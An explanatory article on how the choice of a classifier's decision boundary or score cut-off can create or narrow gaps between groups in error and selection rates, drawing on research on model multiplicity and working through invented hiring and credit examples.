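# How the choice of decision boundary creates or reduces group disparities in a classifier's errors

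## What a decision boundary is and how equal accuracy can hide unequal errors

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes using recorded facts about them, called features. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications into "grant" and "refuse", and employers use them to sort job applications into "hire" and "reject". The features might include an applicant's income or test score. A case's label is its true answer, which usually becomes known only later, once a borrower has repaid or defaulted, for example. A person can write a classifier by hand, but more often a training procedure produces it by adjusting a model until its output matches the labels of past cases as often as possible. Developers keep some labelled cases out of both training and model selection, and use these held-out data to estimate how well the model will do on new people.

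If each feature has its own axis, every case is a point in a space. The classifier divides that space into regions and gives each region an answer. The decision boundary is the line or surface where the answer changes. With two features and a simple rule, it may be a straight line, while a neural network with hundreds of features can produce a boundary with a very complicated shape. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will repay, and then accept every case whose score is at or above a cut-off. In these classifiers, the cut-off determines where the boundary lies.

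Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, observe that developers typically choose between candidate models mainly or only by accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. This can do harm because models with the same accuracy often treat people differently. They can do so mostly because accuracy counts all errors together, regardless of their type or whom they affect.

### Measures for groups

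Here, a qualified person is someone who would do the job well or repay the loan. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people the classifier rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts. These rates have different denominators, so they don't add up to the overall error rate. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are qualified, and its selection rate is the share the classifier accepts.

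The accuracy gap is the difference between two groups in the share of correct decisions. An error-rate gap is a difference in either false negative rate or false positive rate, and it matters which. The selection gap is the difference in selection rate. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, 2023) treats bias as differences like these between groups defined by attributes that are socially meaningful and relevant to the model's purpose. A gap between people born on odd and even days could be computed just as easily, but it would not meet that condition.

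### How one total splits between groups

Suppose everyone belongs to group A or group B. The overall error rate is then a weighted average:

overall error = (A's share of people × A's error rate) + (B's share of people × B's error rate)

Each additional group adds a term of the same form. The equation fixes the sum but not the individual terms. If A makes up 80% of the people, B makes up 20%, and the classifier is wrong about 10% of everyone, then A's error rate could be 12.5% and B's zero, or A's could be zero and B's 50%, or the two rates could fall anywhere on the straight line between those points. Because A has four times as many people, a one-point rise in A's error rate offsets a four-point fall in B's. A small group's error rate can therefore change a lot while the large group's changes only a little. A classifier that is 95% accurate could be wrong about every member of a group that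 makes up 5% of the population.

There are about 17 trillion ways to pick which 10 people out of 100 a classifier gets wrong. Real models would produce few of them, since their boundaries tend to put people with similar features on the same side. But the basic reason equally accurate models can differ is that any given error rate allows different ways to spread the correct predictions over a population, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024).

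A second equation splits the error rate within one group:

group's error rate = (base rate × false negative rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

So two groups can have the same error rate but suffer very different kinds of mistake, and a group with a lower error rate can be worse off in one respect. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell from a photograph whether a celebrity has blond hair. Averaged over ten trained models, the error rate was 2.37% for men and 7.15% for everyone else, but the network missed 62.65% of the blond men and 19.09% of the other blond people. This can happen because so few of the men are blond that missing most of them adds little to the men's error rate. Given the men's false positive rate of 0.93%, the second equation implies that about 2% of them are blond, so a model could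 label every man "not blond" and be right about 98% of the time.

### Two hiring rules with ten errors each

In an invented example, an employer has 100 applicants, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. Half of each group is qualified, so the base rates are equal. Every applicant takes a written test and does a work sample, a short piece of the actual job. The test and the work sample each have a pass mark.

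| | Pass both | Pass test only | Pass work sample only | Pass neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified (40) | 34 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A, unqualified (40) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 34 |
| B, qualified (10) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B, unqualified (10) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The employer considers two rules: hire everyone who passes the test, or hire everyone who passes the work sample. Both are group-blind rules, meaning that they do not use group membership. (A group-aware rule does, for instance by setting a different pass mark for each group.)

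Both hiring rules misclassify 10 of the 100 people. The test-based rule rejects 2 of the 40 qualified people in group A and accepts 2 of the 40 unqualified, for 4 errors among 80 people. In group B, it rejects 5 of the 10 qualified people and accepts 1 of the 10 unqualified, for 6 errors among 20. The rule based on the work sample makes 8 errors in group A, 4 of each kind, and 2 errors in group B, 1 of each kind.

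| | Hire on the test | Hire on the work sample |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, all applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Error rate in A | 5% | 10% |
| Error rate in B | 30% | 10% |
| False negative rate in A | 5% | 10% |
| False negative rate in B | 50% | 10% |
| False positive rate in A | 5% | 10% |
| False positive rate in B | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate in A | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate in B | 30% | 50% |

An employer who compared only the first row would have no reason to prefer either rule. But the test rejects 50% of qualified people from B and 5% of those from A, while the work sample rejects qualified people from both groups at the same rate.

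On a plane with the test score on the horizontal axis and the work sample score on the vertical axis, "hire on the test" is a vertical line at the test's pass mark, with everyone on or to the right of it hired. "Hire on the work sample" is a horizontal line at the other pass mark, with everyone on or above it hired. The lines divide the plane into four quarters. Both rules hire the people in the upper right, who pass both assessments, and reject those in the lower left, who pass neither. If the employer replaces the vertical line with the horizontal one, decisions change only for people in the other two quarters, who pass just one.

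The 8 people at the lower right pass only the test, and they lose the job. Five of them are qualified (4 from A, 1 from B), which adds five errors, and three are unqualified (2 from A, 1 from B), which removes three. The 12 people at the upper left pass only the work sample, and they gain the job. Seven of them are qualified (2 from A, 5 from B), which removes seven errors, and five are unqualified (4 from A, 1 from B), which adds five. The change therefore adds ten errors and removes ten, but group A ends up with four more errors and group B with four fewer. Five of the ten removed errors were rejections of qualified people in B who fail the test but do the work well.

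Under the second rule, group A's errors double from 4 to 8, and two more of its qualified members miss out on a job they would otherwise have had. The total number of errors is the same under both rules, so the employer loses no accuracy by switching. But someone who thinks a change is acceptable only if it leaves nobody worse off would still object.

Comparing the test and the work sample by accuracy assumes that a wrong hire and a wrong rejection cost the employer the same. The test leads to 46 hires, 3 of them unqualified, while the work sample leads to 50 hires, 5 of them unqualified. An employer for whom a bad hire is very expensive might reasonably prefer the test, but would have to justify that choice by the cost of bad hires rather than by accuracy.

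The employer could also hire everyone who passed at least one of the two rules. The boundary would then be an L-shaped line, and the rule would make only 8 errors, all of them unqualified hires, with 6 in A and 2 in B. So two rules can be equally accurate without either being the best available. These percentages are based on few people. Group B has only ten qualified members, so each one rejected adds ten percentage points to its false negative rate. The calculation assumes that the labels are correct. Biased labels, or too few cases from one group, are separate problems.

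### The Rashomon effect

The observation that data rarely single out one model predates the work on group disparities. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) quotes a 1989 textbook by the statisticians McCullagh and Nelder, which says that data "will often point with almost equal emphasis on several possible models". Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different equations have about the same minimum error rate. The term, which is still used, comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to the same incident agree on the facts but tell very different stories.

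Examples in Breiman's paper show how common this might be. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 to predict an outcome, and many of these sets will generally fit within 1% of the best one. Removing a random 2 or 3% of the training cases could produce a quite different decision tree (a classifier built from a sequence of yes-or-no questions) with almost the same error on test data. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting values, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

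Breiman was concerned with explanation. Each of the rival equations gives a different account of which variables matter, so a statistician who infers nature's mechanism from one of them may be mistaking an accident for the mechanism. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates his point that a statistician could not determine which of the models generated the data. It took a while for the literature to apply this point to groups of people. If rival models disagree about which variables matter, they will probably also disagree about some of the people, who may not be spread evenly across groups.

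Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this happens for many real datasets. They focus on noisy tabular data, where the features do not fully determine the outcome. Most hiring and credit records are of this kind.

### Bias as a matter of design

Research on fairness separately reached the same point. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, an essay in the journal *Patterns*, Hooker (2021) disputes the view, held by many researchers, that a trained model only reflects the bias already in its data. On that view, the remedy is to repair the data, for example by giving more weight to cases from a neglected group. Hooker objects that such repairs are costly and that they require knowing in advance which sensitive features are responsible for the bias. They also require full labels for those features and for every proxy, meaning any other feature that can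 stand in for them, as a postcode can for race. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later paper on AI ethics that takes up Hooker's argument, argues that practitioners rarely meet these conditions.

Hooker also argues that a model's design contributes to the harm, so changing the design can reduce it. Some choices that don't look like decisions about fairness when developers make them can affect accuracy for underrepresented groups. Hooker's examples include how long a model trains and whether its developers use differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to prevent anyone from recovering an individual's record from the model.

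In the blond-hair experiment, Hooker and colleagues compared the full network with versions from which they had removed most of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, as companies do to fit a model onto a phone. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, a drop many developers would accept. In relative terms, the false positive rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for everyone else. Both versions were trained on the same data, so the data alone cannot explain the difference.

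Compression raised men's false positive rate by half, from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and everyone else's from 4.12% to about 4.4%. In relative terms, the false negative rate rose by 8.41% for men and 40.30% for everyone else, while the two groups' overall error rates each rose by a little under 25%. Which group lost more from compression therefore depends on the measure. The data also contributed to the disparities, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training set and other blond people 14%, and the compressed models lost performance on rare attributes while keeping most of their overall accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that design matters, but rather weak evidence for how much of the disparity comes from design and how much from data. Since accuracy fell by more than a percentage point, it is also not a clean comparison of equally accurate models.

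### Model multiplicity

Black, Raghavan and Barocas brought the two lines of thought together in a 2022 paper. They gave the name "model multiplicity" to the existence of several equally accurate models that differ in their workings or their predictions. By "equally accurate" they mean that the accuracies are indistinguishable in practice, such as 97.8989% and 97.8990%, and they note that how close the accuracies must be may depend on the application.

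They distinguish two forms of multiplicity. In procedural multiplicity, the models have different boundaries or rely on different features, whether or not their decisions on the available cases differ. They cite two credit models that agree on every applicant, although explanations attribute the first model's decisions to gender and the second's to income and tax payments. In predictive multiplicity, a term from Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), the models make different decisions on some of the available cases. Only predictive multiplicity can change the gaps between groups measured on those cases, because the gaps depend only on the decisions. It does not always change them. If two models differ only in which of two qualified applicants from group A they approve, the decisions change for those two people but the group's error rates stay the same.

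The individuals' complaint is serious in its own right. In the hiring example, the two rules give different answers for 20 of the 100 applicants, the most possible when each rule makes ten errors. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a borrower who is refused by one model but would be approved by an equally accurate one, and who may well question how objective the refusal was.

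Black, Raghavan and Barocas conclude that a developer who selects on accuracy alone may choose, from several equally accurate models, one that is arbitrarily bad by any measure of fairness. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes a similar point about tools that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. A model drawn at random from the good ones may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory of them.

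Some of the choices developers make when building a classifier are close to random. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) sort design choices by how much thought goes into them. A developer may make a choice on purpose, knowing its effect, or follow convention, such as by using a popular type of model that nobody has checked for the task. The choice may also be arbitrary, like the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) studies three such elements in neural networks, including the starting weights and the order of the training cases. Any of these can shift the boundary, and it would be hard to justify a group's higher error rate by the choice of seed.

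Black, Koepke and colleagues published a drawing that applies the idea in the hiring example to credit. They plot the same men and women twice, some creditworthy and some not, and draw a different boundary on each copy. Both models classify about 80% of the people correctly, but the first accepts men and women at very different rates and the second does not. They call a model like the second a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning one that serves the same purpose as well as an existing model does but has a smaller selection gap. The phrase adapts "less discriminatory alternative", a term from American discrimination law. By this definition, the work sample is a less discriminatory alternative to the test, since it closes a selection gap of 20 points. The points in the drawing are made up, so like the hiring example, it proves that such pairs of models are possible but not how often a lender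 would find one.

### The set of good models

To study the question on real data, researchers set a tolerance, often written ε, for how much accuracy a model can lose and still count as equally accurate. The set of good models, which much of the literature calls the Rashomon set, contains every model whose accuracy is within ε of a reference model's. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it this way and leaves the size of ε to the application. A tenth of a percentage point might be large for a bank with millions of borrowers but meaningless for an employer with 100 applicants.

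Ganesh and colleagues give a more general definition that compares models in pairs. Two models match if they differ by no more than a set threshold on every performance measure that matters, and they exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than a threshold on some further measure. If accuracy is the performance measure and the accuracy gap is the further measure, the two hiring rules easily meet this definition, because they have the same accuracy but their accuracy gaps differ by 25 percentage points. Comparing models in pairs can be awkward because, with a tolerance of one point, a model with 91% accuracy matches models at 90% and 92%, but those two do not match each other. Comparing every model with a fixed reference model avoids this.

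Researchers use the term fairness multiplicity when the further measure concerns groups. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes it as models satisfying different fairness criteria, or the same criterion to different degrees. Only a minority of research covers it so far. Of the 80 papers that Ganesh and colleagues reviewed, about 35% dealt with conflicting predictions, and only about 24% covered any form of multiplicity beyond predictions and explanations. Fairness was just one of several such forms.

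For any set of features there is a best possible classifier, called Bayes optimal. Black, Raghavan and Barocas prove that as a model's error approaches that of the best classifier, its predictions must approach the best classifier's too, as long as no case is equally likely to go either way. Models close enough to this limit would therefore largely agree. But the researchers think models in use are far enough from it that they can still disagree widely, and that the usual ways of raising accuracy can increase the disagreement. Flexible models follow the data more closely, which also makes them more sensitive to chance differences in training. In the researchers' example, a straight boundary has about 75% accuracy and a winding one has 92%, but the winding boundary leaves more people where a small change in training could change their classification.

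## Working out whether a gap comes from the data or from the boundary

In the hiring example, the boundary clearly caused the selection gap, because switching to the work sample closed it without reducing accuracy. Most gaps are harder to trace. Suppose a bank finds that its classifier rejects 30% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 15% from another. A different boundary might fix this, or every boundary the bank could draw from its records might produce a similar gap. In the second case, the bank would do better to spend money on improving its records than on searching for another model.

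### Causes in the data

| Cause | Sign | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Few training cases from a group | The group's error rate falls as the training set grows, and its decisions change when the model trains on a different sample | More cases from that group |
| Features that reveal less about a group | The group's error rate stays high with more cases and with other types of model | New features |
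| Biased labels | Often none, because the held-out labels share the bias | A separate measure of the outcome |
| Different base rates | The group with the lower base rate has a higher false negative rate and a lower false positive rate | More informative features for that group |

Biased labels are the hardest to detect. If supervisors underrate good workers from group B, a model that predicts the ratings well will underrate them too, and the held-out ratings will make its mistakes look like correct decisions. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can find such an error from the data without knowing how the bias arose. The same is true of a sample that systematically leaves people out. A bank, for example, normally learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.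 *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021), a study of American credit scores, partly gets around this by checking whether people refused a mortgage defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups whose data differ, so unequal error rates don't prove that a model is bad. They suggest checking whether group membership helps predict the outcome once the model has the features. If it doesn't, the best model overall is also the best for each group, and any remaining gap comes from the groups' different mixes of cases. For example, one group may have more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. An analyst can check this by reweighting the held-out cases so that both groups have the same mix and seeing whether the gap disappears. If membership does help, a shared model that ignores it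 is not the best available for at least one group.

### Changing only the rule

To find the boundary's part in a gap, an analyst can hold the data fixed, change only the rule and see what moves:

1. Keep the same training cases, held-out cases and labels throughout. Record the accuracy and each group's selection rate, false negative rate and false positive rate.
2. Retrain the existing model several times with different random seeds, to see how far the gaps move by chance.
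3. Change one part of the rule at a time, such as the type of model, the weight each group has in training, or whether the model uses group membership.
4. Compare the movement in each gap with the chance movement, and check what happened to accuracy.

If a new boundary shrinks the gap by more than chance would explain, without lowering accuracy, the old boundary was contributing to the gap. If the gap doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that it comes from the data, because the analyst has tried only a few of the possible boundaries.

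Blattner and Nelson ran a test of this kind on 364,979 mortgage applicants. By a standard measure of how well scores rank people by risk, a widely used credit score did 7% worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9% worse for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes. The researchers' own models, built from up to 219 items in credit reports, had the same weakness. They then trained a separate model for each group, and in another trial gave the groups equal weight in training. Neither step changed the gap much, either for complex models or for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.

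Differences in what the credit files contain explained more of the gap, 46% to 53%. For example, the score ranks people with one or two accounts much less accurately than people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants are about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would roughly halve disparities in approval rates. These results are strong evidence that the data were the main cause of the difference in precision. But the ranking measure doesn't depend on any cut-off, so the test doesn't show how much a lender could change the error-rate gaps by moving the boundary.

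*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) similarly reports that, for American mortgage data, removing features from the model did not remove the disparity. This was consistent with group differences embedded in the lending records. However, removing features is only one way to change a decision rule, so other changes might still reduce the disparity.

### Bias, variance and noise

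Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts that call for different remedies. The main prediction for an applicant is the one most models of the same type would make if each were trained on a new random sample of the same size. The best prediction is the one the Bayes optimal classifier makes.

- Noise is the error that remains even with the best prediction, because people with identical features can have different outcomes.
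- Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the best one. This is a technical term and has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance is the error that arises when individual models depart from the main prediction.

group's error rate = noise + bias + variance

For error rates, the terms are weighted averages because two departures can cancel out. When the main prediction differs from the best prediction, a model that departs from the main prediction makes the best one.

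The gap between two groups' error rates is then the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Suppose group A's error rate of 8% consists of 6 points of noise, 1 of bias and 1 of variance, while group B's 16% consists of 7, 5 and 4. Bias contributes 4 points to the gap, variance 3 and noise 1.

A difference in bias means the type of model is not flexible enough to fit both groups, as when a straight boundary suits one group but the other needs a curve, so a different type of model is needed. A difference in variance often comes from combining a small sample with a flexible model, and more cases from the affected group may help. A difference in noise requires new features. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without new information unless it has more bias or variance than the best classifier. Many methods for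 equalising error rates add bias or variance in this way, making predictions worse for one group to match the noise in the other. Chen and colleagues think this makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure additional features.

They also note that noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels out when an analyst compares two models' gaps on the same data. Changing only the decision rule therefore isolates the boundary's contribution to the gap, although for error rates the weights make the cancellation approximate.

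Variance is fairly easy to estimate by retraining on resampled data. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate when there are many features. One partial solution is to plot error against the number of training cases, n. The curve usually follows a power law:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero. What remains is δ, the noise plus whatever bias more data cannot remove.

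Chen and colleagues applied these tools to 32,561 American census records, using a model that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 without using gender. Its false negative rate was 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women, and its false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 cases cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Extending the fitted curves to unlimited data gave gaps of about 4 points in false negatives and 8 in false positives, compared with 6 and 8 on the full data. More records of the same kind would therefore probably reduce the false negative gap somewhat but barely change the false positive gap. By one estimate, noise was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that it explains a good part of the men's higher overall error rate.

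Comparing error rates within smaller subgroups can indicate which features to collect. Among executives and managers, the false negative rate was 41.2% for women and 15.7% for men, a much wider gap than in other occupations. The recorded features may predict pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

The causes appear to differ in two other cases. In predictions of which intensive care patients would die in hospital, Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates although their death rates were similar, 10.9% and 10.3%, so base rates could not explain the gap. In predictions of book ratings from the text of reviews, the average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues estimate that more data on the less represented gender could eliminate this gap. Their method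 assumes the labels are correct, so it cannot detect biased labels.

### Why uncertainty produces unequal errors

Different base rates can cause unequal error rates even if the features are equally informative about both groups and the model makes the best use of them. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, explains how. A credit score is a best guess from incomplete facts, and the less the facts reveal, the closer the guesses stay to the average. Reich considers two groups, H with the higher average ability to repay and L with the lower. The financial features fully explain the difference between them, so the lender gains nothing from knowing who belongs to which group. Scores and errors follow bell curves. For a person with a given ability:

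expected score = ((1 − γ) × group's average ability) + (γ × person's ability)

Here γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. If γ is 1, the score equals the person's ability. As γ falls, the score depends more on the group's average, even though the model isn't given group membership. This happens because members of L tend to have features, such as low income, that are common among people who repay less often.

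In one of Reich's examples, γ is one half, average ability is 0 in group H and −1 in group L, and anyone with an ability above 0 would repay. An applicant with an ability of 1 has an expected score of 0.5 in H but 0 in L. If the lender accepts only scores above 1, about 29% of the people in H who would repay get a loan, compared with about 9% in L. Among people who would not repay, about 2.5% in H and 0.3% in L get a loan. Group L therefore has a lower true positive rate (the share of people who would repay that the lender accepts, or one minus the false negative rate) and a lower false positive rate.

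This pattern helps show whether a gap comes from the data or from the boundary, since a model that is worse at judging one group would tend to make more errors of both kinds for that group. In the census records, women had a lower base rate, a higher false negative rate and a lower false positive rate than men, as Reich's account predicts. Reich found the same pattern in American survey data when predicting who would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. About 93% of people with education beyond high school paid, compared with 89% of the rest. A model that used only assets, debt and income gave the less educated group lower true and false positive rates at every cut-off.

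Reich proves that L's true positive rate can match H's only if L makes up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people who are qualified, or if decisions about L are more accurate. A lower cut-off for L achieves the first, and Reich proposes collecting more data about L to achieve the second. In the survey, adding information such as food security and family structure reduced the average squared error for the less educated group from 0.098 to 0.092 and raised its true positive rate at many cut-offs. However, collecting data costs money, and it may help less when the cut-off is low, because more precise scores also move some people below the cut-off.

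### How the larger group pulls the boundary

A group's size affects the boundary as well as the precision of the estimates. In a 2019 example by the computer scientist Aaron Roth, this happens without any prejudice in the process. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Hardin (2025) re-ran the example and published the fitted models.

A college wants students whose talent is above 115, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. It cannot observe applicants' talent, but it has their grades and their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Each equals the student's talent plus random error. The college trains a model on past students whose talent it knows and admits applicants whose predicted talent is above 115. Reds make up 99% of the students and Blues make up 1%, and both groups are equally talented. But the Blues have more money, so they take the SAT twice and report only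 the better score, which raises a Blue's score by about 8.5 points on average.

Separate models can allow for this. Hardin's were:

Reds' predicted talent = 33.2 + (0.334 × SAT) + (0.334 × grades)

Blues' predicted talent = 25.3 + (0.432 × SAT) + (0.277 × grades)

Training a single model produces the compromise between the groups that has the smallest average error. Because there are 99 Reds for every Blue, a change that helps the Blues lowers this average only if their error falls by more than 99 times as much as the Reds' error rises. A small move from the Reds' best model towards the Blues' model barely raises the Reds' error, but larger moves raise it quickly, so the average error is smallest only about 1% of the way from the Reds' model to the Blues'. Hardin's shared model had a constant of 33.1 and the same weights as the Reds' model. For a Blue with an SAT score of 130 and grades of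 120, it predicts a talent of 116.6, which is high enough for admission, while the Blues' own model predicts 114.7, which is too low.

In Roth's run, separate classifiers had false negative rates of 47% for Reds and 50% for Blues, while the shared one had a gap of 12.5 points. In Hardin's run, the rates for Reds and Blues were 49.1% and 49.7% with separate classifiers, and 49.3% and 38.1% with the shared one. In both runs, the shared classifier rejects a larger share of qualified Reds than of qualified Blues, which puts the majority at a disadvantage. But the Reds' false negative rate hardly changed in Hardin's run. The gap opened because the shared classifier accepted more Blues, including unqualified ones, and their false positive rate rose from 3.8% to 6.3%. If the college had a fixed number of places, the extra Blues would take some of them from Reds.

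This can just as easily disadvantage a minority. If the Reds had retaken the test instead, a model fitted to their inflated scores would have underrated the Blues.

### When hiding group membership narrows a gap

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, found that hiding group membership from a model often makes it fairer, although Roth's example suggests the opposite. They trained pairs of models, one with and one without a protected attribute such as sex or race, on two American census datasets and one dataset of Swiss job seekers. Leaving the attribute out reduced the selection gap by roughly 15% to 80%. Accuracy never fell by more than 1%, and it sometimes rose.

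The effect can be especially strong in logistic regression. If the model uses group membership, it adds the same fixed amount to the sum for every member of a group before converting the sum into a probability. The conversion is steepest at 50%, so this amount changes the probability most there. In one of Höltgen and Oliver's examples, an amount that raises a 90% chance to 95% also raises a 50% chance to 68%. With a cut-off at 50%, many people near the cut-off are therefore accepted or rejected because of their group alone. Höltgen and Oliver also used only education and sex to predict which people in New York earned at least $50,000. Their model predicted that men earned this much if they had at least an associate's degree, but that women did only if they had at least a master's. It was 70.0% accurate, and a model without sex was 69.9% accurate. The difference is small because leaving out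 sex mostly changes decisions about people near the cut-off, whose chances of earning at least $50,000 are close to even.

The two results differ mainly because the models use group membership for different purposes. In Roth's example, the groups are equally talented but a feature overstates the talent of one. A model given group membership can correct the overstatement. In the census data, the groups have different base rates, and a model given group membership can lower the scores of everyone in the group with the lower rate. Hiding membership removes the correction in the first case and the penalty in the second. If the features explain the whole difference between the groups, as in Reich's model, hiding membership changes nothing.

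The choice of measure does not explain the contrast. Höltgen and Oliver measured the selection gap and Roth measured the gap in false negative rates, but Hardin's figures imply that sharing a model also widens the selection gap in Roth's example. The separate models admit about 11% of each group, while the shared model admits about 15% of Blues and 11% of Reds. Accuracy does not distinguish the cases either, because Blues are so few that sharing a model raises the college's overall error rate by only a few thousandths of a percentage point.

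The size of the change also depends on the type of model and the number of people near the cut-off. In American employment data, the largest relative reduction came from a model built from many decision trees, not from logistic regression. Training a separate model for each group requires enough cases from each. In preliminary tests on their own data, Chen and colleagues found that splitting the data raised both groups' error rates.

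These differences can affect who gets help. The Austrian employment service developed but has not deployed a model that lowered women's scores and would deny expensive training to job seekers with the poorest prospects. Höltgen and Oliver imitated it with the Swiss records. One version that used gender put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the excluded category. Without gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the model ranked people almost as well. An analyst who has the group labels can train a model with and without them on the same data to see whether using them widens or narrows the gap.

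### Whether the two can be separated

Training fits the boundary to the data, so it may make no sense to ask whether the data or the boundary caused a gap. Researchers also disagree about how to classify some causes. Blattner and Nelson treat a model's poor fit to a small group as a modelling problem, because reweighting can fix it, but they note that some papers class it as a data problem.

Roth's example shows that the objection is partly right. The gap depends both on the small number of Blues and on a training procedure that minimises average error. If half the students were Blues, the shared model would lie about midway between the two groups' separate models. If the college used separate models, the gap would almost vanish with the data unchanged. So nobody can say how many of Hardin's 11 points are due to the data, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its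 width. But the college can still work out what would happen if it kept its data and changed its rule, which is what it needs to know before choosing a rule.

The three-part split has the same limitation. Variance depends on both the sample and the model's flexibility, and bias depends on both the true pattern and the type of model. Noise comes closest to belonging to the data alone. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) make a similar division. They measure the discrimination inherent in the data by the best accuracy any classifier could reach while keeping group gaps within a set limit, and they attribute a model's shortfall from that accuracy to its development. If one group's records have many more missing values, collecting data will help more than using a more complex model, but if the type of model does not suit a group, more of that group's data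 will not help. However, recording a new feature can change how much discrimination counts as inherent in the data, and choosing what to record is also a design decision.

Sometimes the data are accurate and only the rule is at fault. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) disputes Yann LeCun's claim that machine learning systems are biased when their data are. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire teachers, so classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and the great majority of pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The surnames were correct, so the boards could not have fixed the problem by correcting the data, but assigning pupils in random order would have spread the delay.

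Stinson also separates where a bias lies from who is responsible for it. A bank that traces a gap to thin credit files still chose to base its decisions on those files.

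## Placing the cut-off on a score

If a classifier works from a score, the simplest way to move its boundary is to raise or lower the cut-off. The model and everyone's scores stay the same, and decisions change only for people whose scores fall between the old cut-off and the new one.

Suppose a bank's score is the estimated chance that an applicant will repay, and the estimates are accurate, so 70% of people with a score of 0.7 do repay. If an applicant's chance is p, accepting is correct with probability p and rejecting is correct with probability 1 − p. Changing the decision from reject to accept therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by:

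p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Approving an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying, rather than rejecting them, reduces the bank's expected errors by 0.8. For an applicant with a 50% chance the reduction is zero, because the bank can expect half an error whichever way it decides. The most accurate cut-off is therefore 0.5, and accuracy changes little near it. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.45 changes the decision for 5% of applicants but lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Lowering it to 0.40 changes 10% of decisions and lowers accuracy by one point. The number of changed decisions grows in proportion to the distance the cut-off moves, while the loss of accuracy grows with the square of that distance.

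### A credit example

An invented bank has 1,000 applicants, and its model sorts them into four bands by their chance of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Group B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 200 |

The base rates are 72.5% in A and 58% in B. The bank can set the cut-off at 0.7, which rejects the 0.5 band, or at 0.5, which accepts it. These are the expected results:

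| | Cut-off at 0.7 | Cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Error rate in A | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Error rate in B | 34% | 34% |
| Selection rate in A | 75% | 87.5% |
| Selection rate in B | 40% | 80% |
| False negative rate in A | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| False negative rate in B | 44.8% | 10.3% |
| False positive rate in A | 45.5% | 68.2% |
| False positive rate in B | 19.0% | 66.7% |
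| Accepted applicants in A who repay | 83.3% | 78.6% |
| Accepted applicants in B who repay | 80% | 65% |
| Defaults | 116 | 206 |

The 180 people in the 0.5 band produce 90 errors under either cut-off. At 0.7 the bank turns away 90 good borrowers, and at 0.5 it makes 90 loans that go bad. But moving the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 shrinks the selection gap from 35 points to 7.5. That 27.5-point drop is the difference between the share of group B in the band (40%) and the share of group A (12.5%). With one cut-off for everybody, closing the remaining 7.5 points would reduce accuracy.

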